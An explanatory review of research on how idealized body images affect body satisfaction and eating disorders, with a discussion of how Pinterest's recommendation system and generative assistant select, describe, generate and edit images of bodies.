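# Body image, eating disorders and generative assistants on lifestyle platforms

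## What are aspirational images, and what does a generative assistant do with them?

An aspirational image presents a way of looking, eating or living as something to want, such as a tidy kitchen or a runner's flat stomach. Lifestyle platforms hold billions of these images because people go there to plan outfits and meals. Most of the concern is about images of very slim or very lean people, and images that present food and exercise as ways to get such a body.

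### Body image and eating disorders

Body image is how a person pictures their own body, and what they think and feel about it. Body dissatisfaction is a negative judgement of that body. Researchers measure it as a state (how someone feels at this moment) or as a trait (a lasting tendency), and one can change without the other. The thin ideal is the cultural standard that treats a very slim body as beautiful and desirable. Internalization is taking a standard like that as a personal goal. Upward comparison is measuring oneself against someone judged to be better off, which here means better looking.

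Thinspiration is material, in images or text, that presents thinness or weight loss as something to strive for. Fitspiration does the same for a lean, muscular body, usually in the name of fitness. A picture alone is often not enough to tell which it is. A company can use a photograph of a lean runner to sell shoes, a beginner can use the same photograph for motivation, and someone else can keep it in a collection as a reason not to eat.

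An eating disorder is a diagnosed illness. The World Health Organization (WHO), in *Mental health of adolescents* (2025), says eating disorders involve abnormal eating behaviour and preoccupation with food, usually with concern about weight and shape. Anorexia nervosa combines a strong fear of gaining weight with marked weight loss, according to *Eating Disorders in the Context of Gastrointestinal Diseases*, a 2026 clinical review. People with bulimia nervosa binge repeatedly and then try to compensate for it, which people with binge-eating disorder do not. Disordered eating is a wider term that covers restriction, purging, bingeing or compulsive exercise that may fall short of any diagnosis. Self-harm means deliberately injuring oneself, with or without a wish to die. Researchers call it non-suicidal self-injury when there is no such wish.

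WHO's *World mental health today* (2025) puts the number of people with anorexia or bulimia in 2021 at 16 million, or 0.2% of the world's population. That figure omits binge-eating disorder and symptoms that fall short of a diagnosis. It is also a point prevalence, the share of people who are ill at a given time. Lifetime estimates are much higher. Among women, the 2026 clinical review gives up to 4% for anorexia and about 2% each for bulimia and binge-eating disorder.

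In WHO's figures, the rate rises from 0.1% at ages 10 to 14 to 0.6% at 20 to 24, and is close to zero from 50 onwards. Among people aged 20 to 24, it is 0.8% for women and 0.4% for men. Men and boys make up more than a third of all cases. WHO warns against reading its successive reports as a trend, because each round of estimates also revises the figures for earlier years. Within the newest round, however, the GBD 2023 Mental Disorder Collaborators, in *Updated trends in the global prevalence and burden of mental disorders, 1990–2023*, found notable increases in both anorexia and bulimia over the period, after adjusting for age.

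WHO states that anorexia kills at a higher rate than any other mental disorder. *Systematic Review and Meta‐Analysis of Mortality in Patients With Anorexia Nervosa* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, 2025) more cautiously calls its mortality one of the highest. *Mortality and hospital admissions in people with eating disorders* uses English medical records to report hazard ratios, which compare the rates at which two groups die over the same follow-up. People with any eating disorder diagnosis died at 2.15 times the comparison rate, and people with anorexia at 3.49 times. For bulimia the ratio was 1.20 (confidence interval 0.84 to 2.08), so the data fit both no increase and a doubling. The excess was larger in men (4.60) than in women (1.85). Platforms that assume a person at risk is a young woman will usually be right, but they will overlook some of the people in most danger.

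Self-harm is common among people with eating disorders. *An umbrella review synthesising published systematic review evidence for self-harm and suicidality* summarises earlier reviews, one of which estimated that 51% of patients with an eating or feeding disorder had suicidal thoughts, 40% had engaged in non-suicidal self-injury and 22% had attempted suicide. These rates describe diagnosed patients and don't show whether images contributed to their illness.

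### How a discovery platform chooses pictures

A discovery platform is a service where people browse, search and save images and products for ideas. Pinterest is the usual example. Its images are called "Pins", which users save to themed collections called boards. The minimum age is 13, and higher in some European countries, according to Better Internet for Kids' *What is Pinterest?*, a guide on an EU website. Pinterest had 661 million monthly users in the third quarter of 2026, and Gen Z made up 57% of its audience, according to Social Media Today's *Pinterest reports solid user growth in Q3* (2026).

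Those are roughly the ages at which eating disorders peak. If WHO's worldwide rate of about 0.5% for people in their late teens and twenties applied to Pinterest's Gen Z users, nearly two million of them would have anorexia or bulimia at any one time. The true rate among Pinterest's users could be much higher or lower.

Saving a picture does more than file it. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *UniPinRec*, describe a system that Pinterest has deployed on its core surfaces. The system represents every image as an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar images lie close together. A neural network reads the user's history as a sequence of images, each tagged with what the user did: clicked, saved, shared, hid, or merely saw it. From that sequence the network predicts the embedding of the next image the user will want. During training, each candidate image gets the score

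*s* = λ(*û* · *v*) − log *Q*

where *û* is the predicted embedding, *v* is the candidate's embedding, λ is a scaling factor and *Q* is the estimated chance of drawing that candidate as a training example. Subtracting log *Q* corrects for images that turn up very often. Training pushes the score of the image the user really chose next above the scores of the alternatives.

In use, the system narrows a corpus of millions of images to a manageable set by retrieving those nearest to the prediction. To rank them, the network estimates separate probabilities that this user will click, save, hide and so on for each image. Engineers train the network partly by masking some of the user's past actions and having it recover them.

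Other people's behaviour also affects which Pins a user sees. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a feature that counts how often users across Pinterest have clicked or saved a Pin in the past 90 days, and adds features for how often people return to Pins they have saved. One enthusiastic user could drive a Pin's revisit count, which the designers treated as noise. Search uses similar data. The logs behind *InteractRank* (2025), a search-ranking system, record saves, long clicks, downloads, screenshots, hides and reports.

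In the training objective that Li and colleagues set out, every target is a user action, so a save made in misery counts the same as one made with pleasure. Someone who saves thinspiration every night is therefore shown more of it, just as someone who saves sofas is shown more sofas, except where another rule intervenes (Pinterest blocks some searches and restricts weight-loss advertising). Hiding a picture sends the opposite signal, but people drawn to such pictures may be the least likely to hide them.

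### Pinterest Assistant and Ask Pinterest

A generative assistant answers requests in conversation and may retrieve, create or edit images. Pinterest Assistant entered beta on 30 October 2025 for users in the United States aged 18 and over (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). At launch, users tapped a microphone icon and spoke. Pinterest describes the assistant as replying aloud and showing visual results (ChannelX, 2025). It chooses those results by comparing the user's saves and boards with the saves of people with similar taste, according to Engadget's *Pinterest has its own AI assistant now*. The taste profile described above therefore shapes the conversation from the first turn.

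Access has since widened. In a press release of 18 November 2026, Pinterest described the assistant as "fully implemented on iOS in the US", with conversations over several turns and an experimental full-screen version. The adults-only condition may well still apply, but the release does not mention age. Written confirmation would be useful because the service is open to 13-year-olds.

Pinterest announced Ask Pinterest, a separate app, in June 2026. Social Media Today reported that Pinterest meant it for decisions in several steps, such as furnishing a room over time, and designed it to keep context across sessions. Pinterest called the app "experimental" in a statement to Retail Dive. It launched only in the United States, with limited access according to ContentGrip's *Pinterest rolls out limited-access AI shopping app Ask Pinterest*, and Pinterest appears not to have opened it further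 since.

EMARKETER's *Pinterest expands its AI stack with ad tools* lists planning meals around a budget and dietary restrictions as one use of the app. Most people ask for this because of an allergy, their religion or a tight budget. For a few, a growing list of forbidden foods is an early sign of illness. This is a vulnerability cue, meaning something in a request or its context that suggests an eating disorder or a risk of one. An app that stores earlier sessions could in principle detect that the list is growing, whereas a search box processes only one query at a time. The stored sessions could also make the app better at helping the user restrict what they eat.

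### Five things an assistant can do with a body image

"Show me holiday party dresses that fit my style" is one of Pinterest's sample requests. Answering it sets several operations going at once, and the company's part in the result differs from one to the next. (Legal liability is a separate matter.)

An image search finds pictures of bodies that other people, rather than the company, made and posted. The company decides which pictures its index holds and which searches it answers. A user who can't find a picture on Pinterest may find it on another site.

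Ranking adds a choice that neither the uploader nor the user made. When somebody asks for running tips, the bodies they see first depend on the company's model and the actions the company trained it to predict. Ranking also works when nobody has asked for anything, because the chosen picture can arrive as a push notification on a phone that isn't in use. Li and colleagues report a 0.91% rise in push notification opens.

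When an assistant describes a picture, the words are the company's own, and an assistant that speaks its replies will describe pictures often. "A cropped jacket over wide trousers" describes what is in the photograph, but calling the same outfit "slimming" adds a judgement about bodies and hints at what the user ought to want.

When the assistant generates a picture, no photographer or uploader shares responsibility for it. The user writes the prompt, but a prompt for a summer outfit doesn't specify a body, so the generator produces one based on training data the company chose, with whatever bias that data carries. *Pinterest Canvas* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest filtered more than 17 billion text-image pairs down to 2.6 billion to train its own image model, and lists control over safety as one advantage of training its own. The paper also explains that Pinterest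 has mostly avoided generating new pictures in answer to searches because the results "may not correspond to anything that exists or can be acted upon". This refers to fashion looks and home decor, but it applies even more to bodies, since a generated body may be one that no living person has.

When an assistant edits a user's selfie to make her look thinner, it invites her to compare herself with a thinner version of herself. In ordinary upward comparison, the better-looking person is someone else, and the user can always attribute the difference to a trainer or good lighting. The company is as responsible for the edited image as for one generated from scratch, because its model drew the new body. The user also has a stronger claim to the edit than to a newly generated image, because the picture is hers and she asked for the change.

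Pinterest's announced editing tools focus on rooms and products. Restyle, which Pinterest announced in September 2026 for a beta in the United States and Canada, reworks a photo of a room. The main case studies for Canvas replace the backgrounds of product pictures and extend images at the top and bottom. General-purpose image models, which users steer by prompt, are not limited to these uses.

The five are not listed in order of danger. An edit reaches the one person who requested it, while a change to the ranking model reaches hundreds of millions of people, most of whom will never know it happened.

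### Effect sizes, moods and illnesses

Studies of body dissatisfaction use many different questionnaires, so a difference of six points in one cannot be set directly against a difference of six points in another. A standardized effect size solves this by expressing the difference between groups in standard deviations, the standard deviation being a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average:

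*d* = (mean of group A − mean of group B) / standard deviation

In an invented example, one group looks at fashion models and then averages 54 on a 100-point scale of dissatisfaction, while another looks at landscapes and averages 48. The standard deviation is 20, so *d* is 6/20, or 0.3. By the statistician Jacob Cohen's rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.3 means that a random member of the first group would be more dissatisfied than a random member of the second about 58 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

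A result like that describes how people feel minutes after looking at an image, and the feeling can pass within hours. An eating disorder is a pattern of behaviour that lasts for weeks or months and damages a person's health or daily life. These disorders are also too rare for an experiment of ordinary size to detect a change in how many people have them. At WHO's rate of 0.8%, about four in a group of 500 women in their early twenties would have anorexia or bulimia before seeing any pictures. Studies of illness have to follow large numbers of people for years, and they report risk ratios or hazard ratios instead of *d*.

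Small effects can still be harmful. Suppose that proneness to eating disorders follows a bell curve and that the 0.8% of people who are ill are those beyond a cut-off at its high end. A lasting upward shift of the whole curve by a tenth of a standard deviation would raise their share to about 1.05%, nearly a third more cases, though few individuals would notice the change. But a questionnaire that people fill in straight after viewing pictures doesn't measure proneness to illness or show whether a change lasts.

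## Do idealized images make people less satisfied with their bodies?

On average, idealized images make people slightly less satisfied with their bodies, at least briefly, as measured by questionnaires. Psychologists have run similar experiments on this for more than twenty years, first with pictures from magazines and television and later with Instagram posts, and most of these experiments find a drop in satisfaction. Psychologists disagree about how much of the drop is real, how many people it affects and whether it lasts until the next day.

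### A typical experiment

Castellanos Silva and Steins (2023), in *Social media and body dissatisfaction in young adults*, recruited 226 adults, mostly through Instagram. Participants first rated their mood and their dissatisfaction with their appearance from 1 to 100, then answered questionnaires about how often they compare themselves with better-looking people and how much they share common ideals of beauty. Software randomly assigned each participant to one of two sets of 20 pictures, which they viewed for ten seconds each. Afterwards they rated their mood and dissatisfaction again.

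One set of images showed slim, athletic women and muscular men. The other showed women and men of many shapes, some with acne, body hair or a physical disability. The researchers left out captions, likes and comments so that participants would react only to the images.

Random assignment allows a conclusion about cause because it spreads people who already dislike their bodies roughly evenly across the groups being compared. In a survey, such people may have sought out pictures of slim people, so a link between the pictures and dissatisfaction can't show which came first.

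Dissatisfaction rose from 43.3 to 47.0 among people who saw the ideal bodies and fell from 47.0 to 42.0 among those who saw the varied ones. The two changes differed by 8.7 points, or about 0.4 of a standard deviation, and more than half of that difference came from the second group's drop. If the comparison group had looked at landscapes (a common choice) and not changed, the effect would have been less than half the size. The result also depended on the ratings taken beforehand, because the groups started nearly four points apart by chance and the five-point gap between them at the end was not statistically significant on its own.

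### Comparison and internalization

Researchers usually explain the drop in body satisfaction by upward comparison, which means comparing yourself with someone who seems better off. The psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in 1954 that people judge themselves against others when they have no objective standard, and there is none for attractiveness. But a viewer who notices what she has in common with the person in the picture may feel inspired and rate herself higher, which psychologists call assimilation. If she notices the differences, she is likely to rate herself lower, which they call contrast.

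*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Social Media Exposure to Upward Comparison* (2023) describes an earlier review by Gerber and colleagues of more than 60 years of comparison research. The usual reaction was contrast, in which people judge themselves less favorably after comparing themselves with someone better off. Assimilation, in which people see themselves as more like that person, was weak and appeared only when experimenters primed people for it. Fitness pictures meant to inspire therefore depend on the less common reaction.

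Internalization works more slowly. Seeing a slim body matters more to someone who has made the thin ideal a personal goal, but three minutes of pictures are unlikely to give anyone a new goal. Experimenters therefore tend to treat internalization as a trait participants already have. Castellanos Silva and Steins found that the pictures affected people more if they had internalized the ideal. This difference explained a further 4.7% of the variation in how scores changed, and a tendency to compare upward explained a further 2.0%. Both results are statistically significant, but they leave most of the variation between people unexplained.

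Researchers use mediation analysis to test whether idealized images make people less satisfied with their bodies by prompting them to compare themselves with others. They measure how much the pictures increase comparison (*a*) and how strongly comparison is associated with dissatisfaction among people who saw the same pictures (*b*). The product *a* × *b* estimates the part of the effect that occurs through comparison. Tiggemann and Zaccardo's 2015 experiment with fitspiration found that comparison mediated the effect, as Knight and Preston (2025) note in *What is the impact of viewing social media style images*. Castellanos Silva and Steins tested a narrower measure, people's judgements of sexual attractiveness, and found no significant mediation.

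A weakness of this method is that experimenters randomly assign the pictures, but not whether viewers compare themselves with the people in them. If some viewers feel bad first and compare themselves afterwards, *a* × *b* can be the same. Many experiments don't measure comparison, and the 2023 meta-analysis reports that comparison could only be inferred. It is still the best-supported explanation for the drop in body satisfaction, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that the drop occurs.

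### How large is the effect?

A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. In the results below, a negative number means people felt worse after seeing idealized images.

*The effect of experimental presentation of thin media images on body satisfaction* (Groesz and colleagues, 2002) pooled 25 experiments with pictures from the mass media. Women felt worse about their bodies after seeing thin models than after seeing average-size models, plus-size models or objects. *The role of the media in body image concerns among women* (Grabe, Ward and Hyde, 2008) covered 77 studies. The average effect sizes were −0.28 for body dissatisfaction, −0.39 for internalization of the thin ideal and −0.30 for eating behaviours and beliefs. These averages combine experiments with surveys, so they are not pure estimates of cause and effect.

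Estimates for social media differ by a factor of two. De Valle and colleagues (2021), in *Social media, body image, and the question of causation*, compared appearance-ideal pictures with material unrelated to appearance in 24 experimental samples totaling 3,816 people. The average effect was −0.61, though it shrank when they removed outliers. The 2023 meta-analysis, which covered 48 articles and 7,679 people, found an average effect on body image of −0.31, with a confidence interval from −0.41 to −0.22. The second estimate is probably the better guide because it is based on more research and is close to what Grabe, Ward and Hyde found for older media, while a few extreme studies seem to have inflated the first.

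An effect of −0.31 means that average body satisfaction was 0.31 standard deviations lower among people who saw idealized pictures than among those who saw neutral ones. If satisfaction follows a bell curve, the average person who saw idealized pictures would be more satisfied than about 38% of the neutral group, compared with 50% for that group's own average member. The confidence interval for the 38% figure runs from 34% to 41%. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, the difference is about eight points. The two curves would still overlap by almost 88%, so many people who saw idealized pictures would be more satisfied with their bodies than many who saw neutral ones.

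In some of the experiments, people scrolled through their own accounts instead of looking at pictures a researcher had chosen. The average effect was about the same, which makes it less likely that the effect came from researchers picking unusually provocative pictures.

The review doesn't establish how its finding applies to a discovery platform. Its literature search named Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat and TikTok, but not Pinterest. Someone who types a query is also in a different position from a study participant who is handed 20 pictures. She may be looking for a haircut and pay no attention to the model's body, or she may be looking for the body itself.

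### Lean bodies, transformations and food

Fitspiration lowers body satisfaction too, although it looks healthier than thinspiration. Valerie Gruest and Nathan Walter analysed 26 experiments with 6,111 people aged 18 to 33 in seven countries. According to their publisher's announcement, *‘Fitspiration’ posts may do more harm than good for young adults* (2026), people who saw fitspiration compared themselves with others more, felt worse about their bodies and reported more negative emotions than people who saw other content. They also felt more motivated to diet and exercise.

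In Scientific American's *An Olympian scientist explains why online fitness content can be dangerous*, Gruest disputes that the extra motivation from fitspiration is a benefit. She argues that it is motivation to achieve a particular body rather than to be healthy, and that much of this content promotes restriction and extreme training. She may be right about the content, but researchers who ask people about their motivation minutes after showing them the pictures can't tell whether they are about to take up jogging or punish themselves.

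In *Rethinking fitspiration in social media*, Song, Du and colleagues (2026) found that both fitspiration and thinspiration lowered women's appreciation of their bodies, and of what their bodies can do, compared with scenery. Thinspiration had the larger effect, although the researchers had expected fitspiration to be worse. They randomly assigned 414 female students in China to view thinspiration, fitspiration or scenery. The body pictures came from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, and the researchers blurred the models' faces.

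Before-and-after pictures also suggest that the viewer could achieve a similar change. In *The impact of viewing thinness and fitness transformation images*, Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) prompted 137 Chinese women four times a day for a week to look at a picture for five seconds and then answer questions. Some saw transformations, and others saw a single thin or fit body. Body dissatisfaction and emotions did not differ significantly between the two formats. But women who saw fitness transformations reported stronger intentions to diet, binge and work out than women who saw only fit bodies. Thinness transformations did not have this effect. Since nobody saw neutral pictures, the experiment can't show whether both formats lower satisfaction equally or neither does. It does suggest that researchers who measure only dissatisfaction could miss a change in what people intend to do.

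There is much less evidence on pictures of food, which are common on lifestyle platforms. *Association of Body Image, Body Weight and Social Media Use*, a review from March 2026, describes an experiment by Cossu and colleagues in which 129 women viewed either "clean eating" posts or ordinary food posts for five minutes. Body satisfaction did not change significantly overall, but the change differed between the two groups. This may mean that the clean-eating posts did some harm, but one experiment of that size is weak evidence.

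### Experiments that found nothing

Gow, Henderson and colleagues (2025), in *Impact on women's body satisfaction of exposure to postpartum imagery*, expected new mothers to be especially sensitive to idealized images. They showed 15 Instagram pictures of slim or average-size women, taken from a hashtag about bodies after childbirth, to 308 Australian women who had given birth in the past two years. Two of the three groups also saw posts with health information. Body satisfaction didn't fall in any group. Among the women who saw only the body pictures, it rose by 2.4 points out of 100. That rise could be due to chance, but the spread of their answers makes a true fall of more than a point unlikely.

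The study has two weaknesses. The researchers switched the survey from one group to the next by hand instead of assigning women at random, and every group saw pictures of bodies, so we don't know how the ratings would have changed if the women had seen 15 landscapes instead. Gow and colleagues suggest two explanations that their experiment did not test: pregnancy may protect women against such pictures, or heavy users of social media may have become desensitized to them.

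The setting may also matter. Knight and Preston showed pictures of slim women in gym clothes to 96 students in a laboratory, for two seconds at a time, and asked them to press a key whenever a picture repeated. The students' body satisfaction did not change. Another 134 women used their own phones to look at the same kind of pictures on an Instagram profile for five minutes, and the researchers reported a significant fall in body satisfaction (*p* = .003).

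This evidence can't show that laboratories underestimate what happens on a phone. Average satisfaction in the phone experiment was 49.35 before and 49.32 after, which is hard to reconcile with the reported test result. Even the share of variation attributed to the pictures in that test would amount to a fall of only about two points. Participants were also not randomly assigned to the laboratory or the phone experiment, and the key-pressing task may have distracted the laboratory group from the bodies.

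*Does media literacy mitigate risk* cites two earlier experiments in which satisfaction held steady or rose after people saw thin models. It also cites meta-analyses by two sceptics. Amanda Holmstrom judged the effects of such images weak in 2004, and the psychologist Christopher Ferguson concluded in 2013 that they appear only in people who are already vulnerable.

Ferguson's conclusion is compatible with the averages above. A mean drop of 0.31 could come from everyone feeling slightly worse, or from a third of people feeling worse by almost a full standard deviation and the rest feeling no different. Most experiments can't distinguish these possibilities, because each person sees only one set of pictures and her reaction to the other set is unknown. The differences between people do give Ferguson's conclusion some support. Groesz and colleagues found larger effects in women who readily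 start thinking about thinness when they see thin images, and Castellanos Silva and Steins found larger effects in people who had internalized the ideal.

This is not especially reassuring for a platform, because the 2023 meta-analysis left out studies of clinical populations, and some experimenters exclude anyone who has ever had an eating disorder. If the effect falls mostly on vulnerable people, averages from such samples understate how much it affects them.

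Ferguson has also argued that friends matter more than media. In a study of teenage girls that he and colleagues published in 2013, peers influenced body dissatisfaction more than television or social media did, as PsyPost reported in *Peer pressure trumps ‘thin’ ideals in the media* (2013). Media could still have a smaller effect, and the distinction between peers and media has since become harder to draw because peers post much of what people see on most social networks.

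### Demand effects and missing studies

Sceptics also worry about demand effects, in which participants work out what the experimenter expects and answer accordingly. The typical design makes this easy, because a person rates her body, looks at twenty models and rates her body again. In the experiment by Castellanos Silva and Steins, participants filled in questionnaires about comparison and beauty ideals just before seeing the pictures, and 92% of them said that Instagram was mainly bad for their well-being. Participants with that belief could easily have guessed the expected result.

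In *Does Exposure to Thin Ideal Bodies Increase Self-Disgust?*, Rabarbari, Ascione and colleagues (2026) told 59 women in Barcelona what the study was about, showed them 15 thin models and had them compare themselves with each one. The study had no control group. Body satisfaction fell from 5.82 to 5.47 on a nine-point scale, only about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the researchers call their results upper-bound estimates. If participants' willingness to please researchers could easily produce large effects, this design should have produced one.

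Other results are also hard to explain by demand alone. Gow and colleagues told the new mothers that they would answer questions about body image before and after looking at Instagram pictures, yet their satisfaction did not fall. Song and colleagues expected fitspiration to do more damage than thinspiration but found the opposite. Groesz and colleagues found larger effects when each woman saw one kind of picture than when she saw several, even though a woman who sees both thin and average models can more easily guess the hypothesis. Demand may still contribute, and a better test would be to persuade half the participants in an experiment to expect an improvement.

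The other criticism is publication bias. Journals prefer positive results, so experiments that found no effect may have gone unpublished. Researchers can look for missing studies by plotting each study's effect against its precision. Small studies scatter widely, and if those with weak or opposite results are missing, the plot looks lopsided. The plot in the 2023 meta-analysis looks lopsided, but while one statistical test found evidence of bias (*p* = .007), another did not (*p* = .75).

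The team then applied a correction called trim-and-fill, which adds imaginary studies until the plot is symmetrical. After it added nine, the average effect over all outcomes, including mood and self-esteem, shrank from −0.24 to −0.18. If the effect on body image shrank in proportion, it would go from −0.31 to about −0.23, and the average viewer would stand 41st in the line instead of 38th. The correction is rough, since small studies can differ from large ones for other reasons. The team had also searched for unpublished dissertations and asked researchers for unpublished data, so it is less likely to have missed studies that found no effect. Publication bias has probably inflated the effect but is unlikely to explain all of it.

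Missing study materials may be a more serious problem. Smailes, Aleksandra and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the availability/findability of stimuli employed in social media and body image research*, checked the 36 articles behind the analysis by de Valle and colleagues and found the complete set of pictures for only two. Twelve of the 38 studies in those articles only described their pictures in general terms. Without the original pictures, when a later experiment fails to find an effect, researchers can't check whether the first result was a fluke or the first experiment used more striking pictures.

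### Men and teenagers

Participants in the 2023 meta-analysis were 22 years old on average, and three-quarters were women. The effect did not vary significantly with the average age of a study's participants or the share who were women. This is weak evidence that everyone reacts alike, because it comes from comparing whole studies rather than individuals, and few studies included many men or teenagers. Gruest and Walter also found similar patterns across gender and age, but their analysis included no one under 18.

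In an experiment by Castellanos Silva and Steins, dissatisfaction rose by about nine points among the 22 men who saw ideal bodies, compared with about two points among the women. The pictures included shirtless, muscular men. With so few men, the difference may well be noise, and the researchers saw no difference in tendency between the sexes. But the results don't support the assumption that idealized images don't affect men.

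The evidence on teenagers conflicts. Groesz and colleagues found a stronger effect in participants under 19, but the pictures they used predated social media. The 2023 meta-analysis cites a survey of 1,000 Dutch 14- and 15-year-olds who reported more positive than negative emotions when they compared themselves with others online. Teenagers may still see a glamorous older person as someone they could become, which would favour assimilation. They may also be reluctant to admit in a survey that such comparisons make them feel bad. This is one of the more serious gaps in the research because Pinterest has 13-year-old users.

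### Pictures of other bodies

In the experiment by Castellanos Silva and Steins, people who saw varied bodies ended up more satisfied with their bodies than they began. Moreno-Padilla, Delgado-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in *Self-comparison with influencers but not general Instagram use*, in which 327 college women viewed several kinds of pictures on their own phones. Fit and thin bodies lowered satisfaction compared with control pictures, and plus-size bodies raised it.

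Women may have felt better because they compared themselves favorably with the person in the picture, rather than because they became more accepting of all bodies, as advocates of body positivity would like to believe. The improvement was larger in women who often compare themselves with influencers, and these women also reacted more strongly to the thin and fit pictures. If comparison explains the improvement, the picture reassures viewers at the expense of the person in it, and may not comfort viewers who are larger than that person.

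Body-positive posts can have drawbacks even when they help. The 2023 meta-analysis describes an experiment by Cohen and colleagues in which the posts improved young women's mood and body satisfaction but also led them to think of themselves more in terms of their looks. Body-positive text seems to help less than body-positive images. Experimenters who added body-positive captions to photographs of conventionally attractive women found no improvement.

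In the 2023 meta-analysis, the gap between idealized images and pictures of less idealized people was −0.16 across all outcomes, smaller than the −0.27 gap between idealized images and neutral pictures. If seeing less idealized people reliably raised satisfaction, the first gap should be larger. It may be smaller because any picture of a body reminds people of their own. However, De Valle and colleagues found a gap of −0.68 between ideal pictures and other pictures of people's appearance, slightly larger than the gap for unrelated material, although the estimate was only borderline significant (*p* = .05). Varied bodies are probably better for viewers than uniformly slim ones, but whether they are better than no bodies at all is an open question.

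### How long does it last?

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers show people pictures for one to ten minutes and measure the effect straight afterwards. A few researchers, including Pan and colleagues, have repeated the exposure daily for about a week, but asking someone how she feels after each picture doesn't show whether the previous day's picture still bothers her.

Most studies that follow people for longer measure social media use in general rather than exposure to idealized images. De Valle and colleagues combined ten samples, with 5,177 people, and found that social media use had a correlation of −0.08 with body image over time, which accounts for less than 1% of the differences between people. Because social media use here includes activities such as messaging friends, this result can't show whether idealized images have a lasting effect. It is evidence against the idea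 that time online is enough by itself to make most people dislike their bodies.

Gruest told Scientific American that a typical experiment uses roughly 10 to 27 pictures, which a person can scroll past in a minute, and that the cumulative effect is what matters. A study by Midgley and colleagues, cited in the 2023 meta-analysis, offers some evidence that effects accumulate within a single session. People browsed their own feeds and rated themselves after each post, and the small drops added up to lower self-esteem, mood and life satisfaction by the end. Over months the effects could keep adding up, or people could get used to the pictures, as Gow and colleagues suspect the new mothers did. No experiment has run long enough to show which happens. Even if each drop fades within the hour, a person who looks at such pictures every evening will spend part of every evening less satisfied with her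 body.

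## Can such images contribute to eating disorders or self-harm?

Idealized images probably contribute to some eating disorders, mostly in people who are already vulnerable, but nobody has shown this directly. The argument depends on a sequence in which a person sees the images and feels worse about her body, the feeling becomes a lasting attitude, the attitude leads to disordered eating, and the disordered eating becomes an illness. Researchers have mostly studied these steps separately, in different people and with different methods.

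If images contribute to eating disorders through a chain of steps, the effect shrinks with each step. Suppose, using invented numbers, that exposure to images has a correlation of 0.3 with dissatisfaction, dissatisfaction has a correlation of 0.4 with disordered eating, and disordered eating has a correlation of 0.5 with later illness. If there is no other route from images to illness, the correlation between them is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.06, which is usually too small to detect in a study of 500 people. We should therefore expect a weak overall correlation whether or not every step is real.

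### From a bad moment to a lasting attitude

Blackburn and Hogg (2024), in *#ForYou?*, showed 273 women aged 18 to 28 either neutral TikTok videos or pro-anorexia ones, which glamorize disordered eating. Body satisfaction fell most among the women who saw the pro-anorexia videos, and these women also agreed more strongly with society's beauty standards afterwards. Most experimenters treat this agreement, called internalization, as a stable trait, so a rise within one session is surprising. The women may have agreed briefly with what they had just watched, without adopting a new goal. Satisfaction also fell in the neutral group, so part of the drop must have another cause, perhaps answering questions about their bodies twice.

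In *Body talk and the internalization of the ideal body image*, Ito, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025) surveyed 386 women and 216 men at Japanese universities twice, four weeks apart. Students who had seen more thin-ideal images online at the start had internalized the thin ideal more by the end, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting level. Among women, this increase was associated with greater dissatisfaction with body fat.

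This is better evidence than a single survey, because the students reported the exposure first. But they chose what they looked at, and someone already starting to adopt the thin ideal may have sought out such pictures. With only two rounds of questionnaires, the researchers couldn't show that internalization rose before dissatisfaction did.

*TikTok and Eating Disorders* (Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain, 2026), a review, describes a study in which Maes and Vandenbosch surveyed 229 Belgian girls three times over about nine months. The study compared each girl with her own average, to test whether she liked her body less than usual after a period of using TikTok more than usual. Lasting differences between girls, such as some always using TikTok more and liking their bodies less, therefore didn't affect the result. The girls' TikTok use didn't predict their later body image, and their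 body image didn't predict their later use. However, the sample was much too small to rule out a modest effect, and the girls reported how much they used TikTok, which is a poor guide to what they watched.

### From dissatisfaction to illness

The next step, from body image concerns to eating disorders, has better support. *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Risk Factors and Prodromal Symptoms* (Yamamiya and Stice, 2026) combined four American trials of body-acceptance programmes. The 1,883 girls and women in the analysis had all reported body image concerns. Interviewers assessed them for eating disorders at the start and then every year for three years. During the study, 328 of them (17.4%) developed an eating disorder, counting milder forms that don't meet the full criteria. The paper gives a lifetime figure of about 8.6% for women in general.

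The results are odds ratios. If *p* is the probability of an event, its odds are

odds = *p* / (1 − *p*)

and an odds ratio is the number by which a risk factor multiplies them. Among White participants, the largest group, each extra point on a five-point scale of body dissatisfaction multiplied the odds of an eating disorder by 1.95 (confidence interval 1.56 to 2.45). For a woman with the average risk of 17.4%, the odds are 0.21. One more point of dissatisfaction raises them to 0.41, which is a risk of about 29%. For internalization of the thin ideal the ratio was 2.22.

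Odds ratios depend on the scale used to measure each factor, so Yamamiya and Stice also report a success rate difference. If one woman who became ill is paired at random with one who didn't, the success rate difference is the chance that the first had the higher score at the start, minus the chance that the second did. For body dissatisfaction it was 0.26, which means that the woman who became ill had the higher score in about 63 pairs out of 100. Internalization predicted illness slightly less well (0.23). Negative affect, a tendency towards sadness, anxiety and similar feelings, predicted it clearly better than either (0.37), and so did restrictive eating (0.40). Apart from body weight, the factors predicted illness about equally well in every ethnic group the researchers compared.

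Other long-term studies also found that body image concerns predict later eating problems. *Risk factors for eating disorders*, a rapid review, describes an eight-year study of adolescent girls in which pressure to be thin, internalization and body dissatisfaction all predicted later bulimia, binge-eating disorder or purging disorder. In another group of teenage girls and boys, body image concerns predicted disordered eating that persisted ten years later. In *Development of transdiagnostic clinical risk prediction models for 12-month onset and course*, which covers 963 Australians aged 11 to 19, psychological distress and concerns about weight and shape were the most important predictors of an eating disorder within a year.

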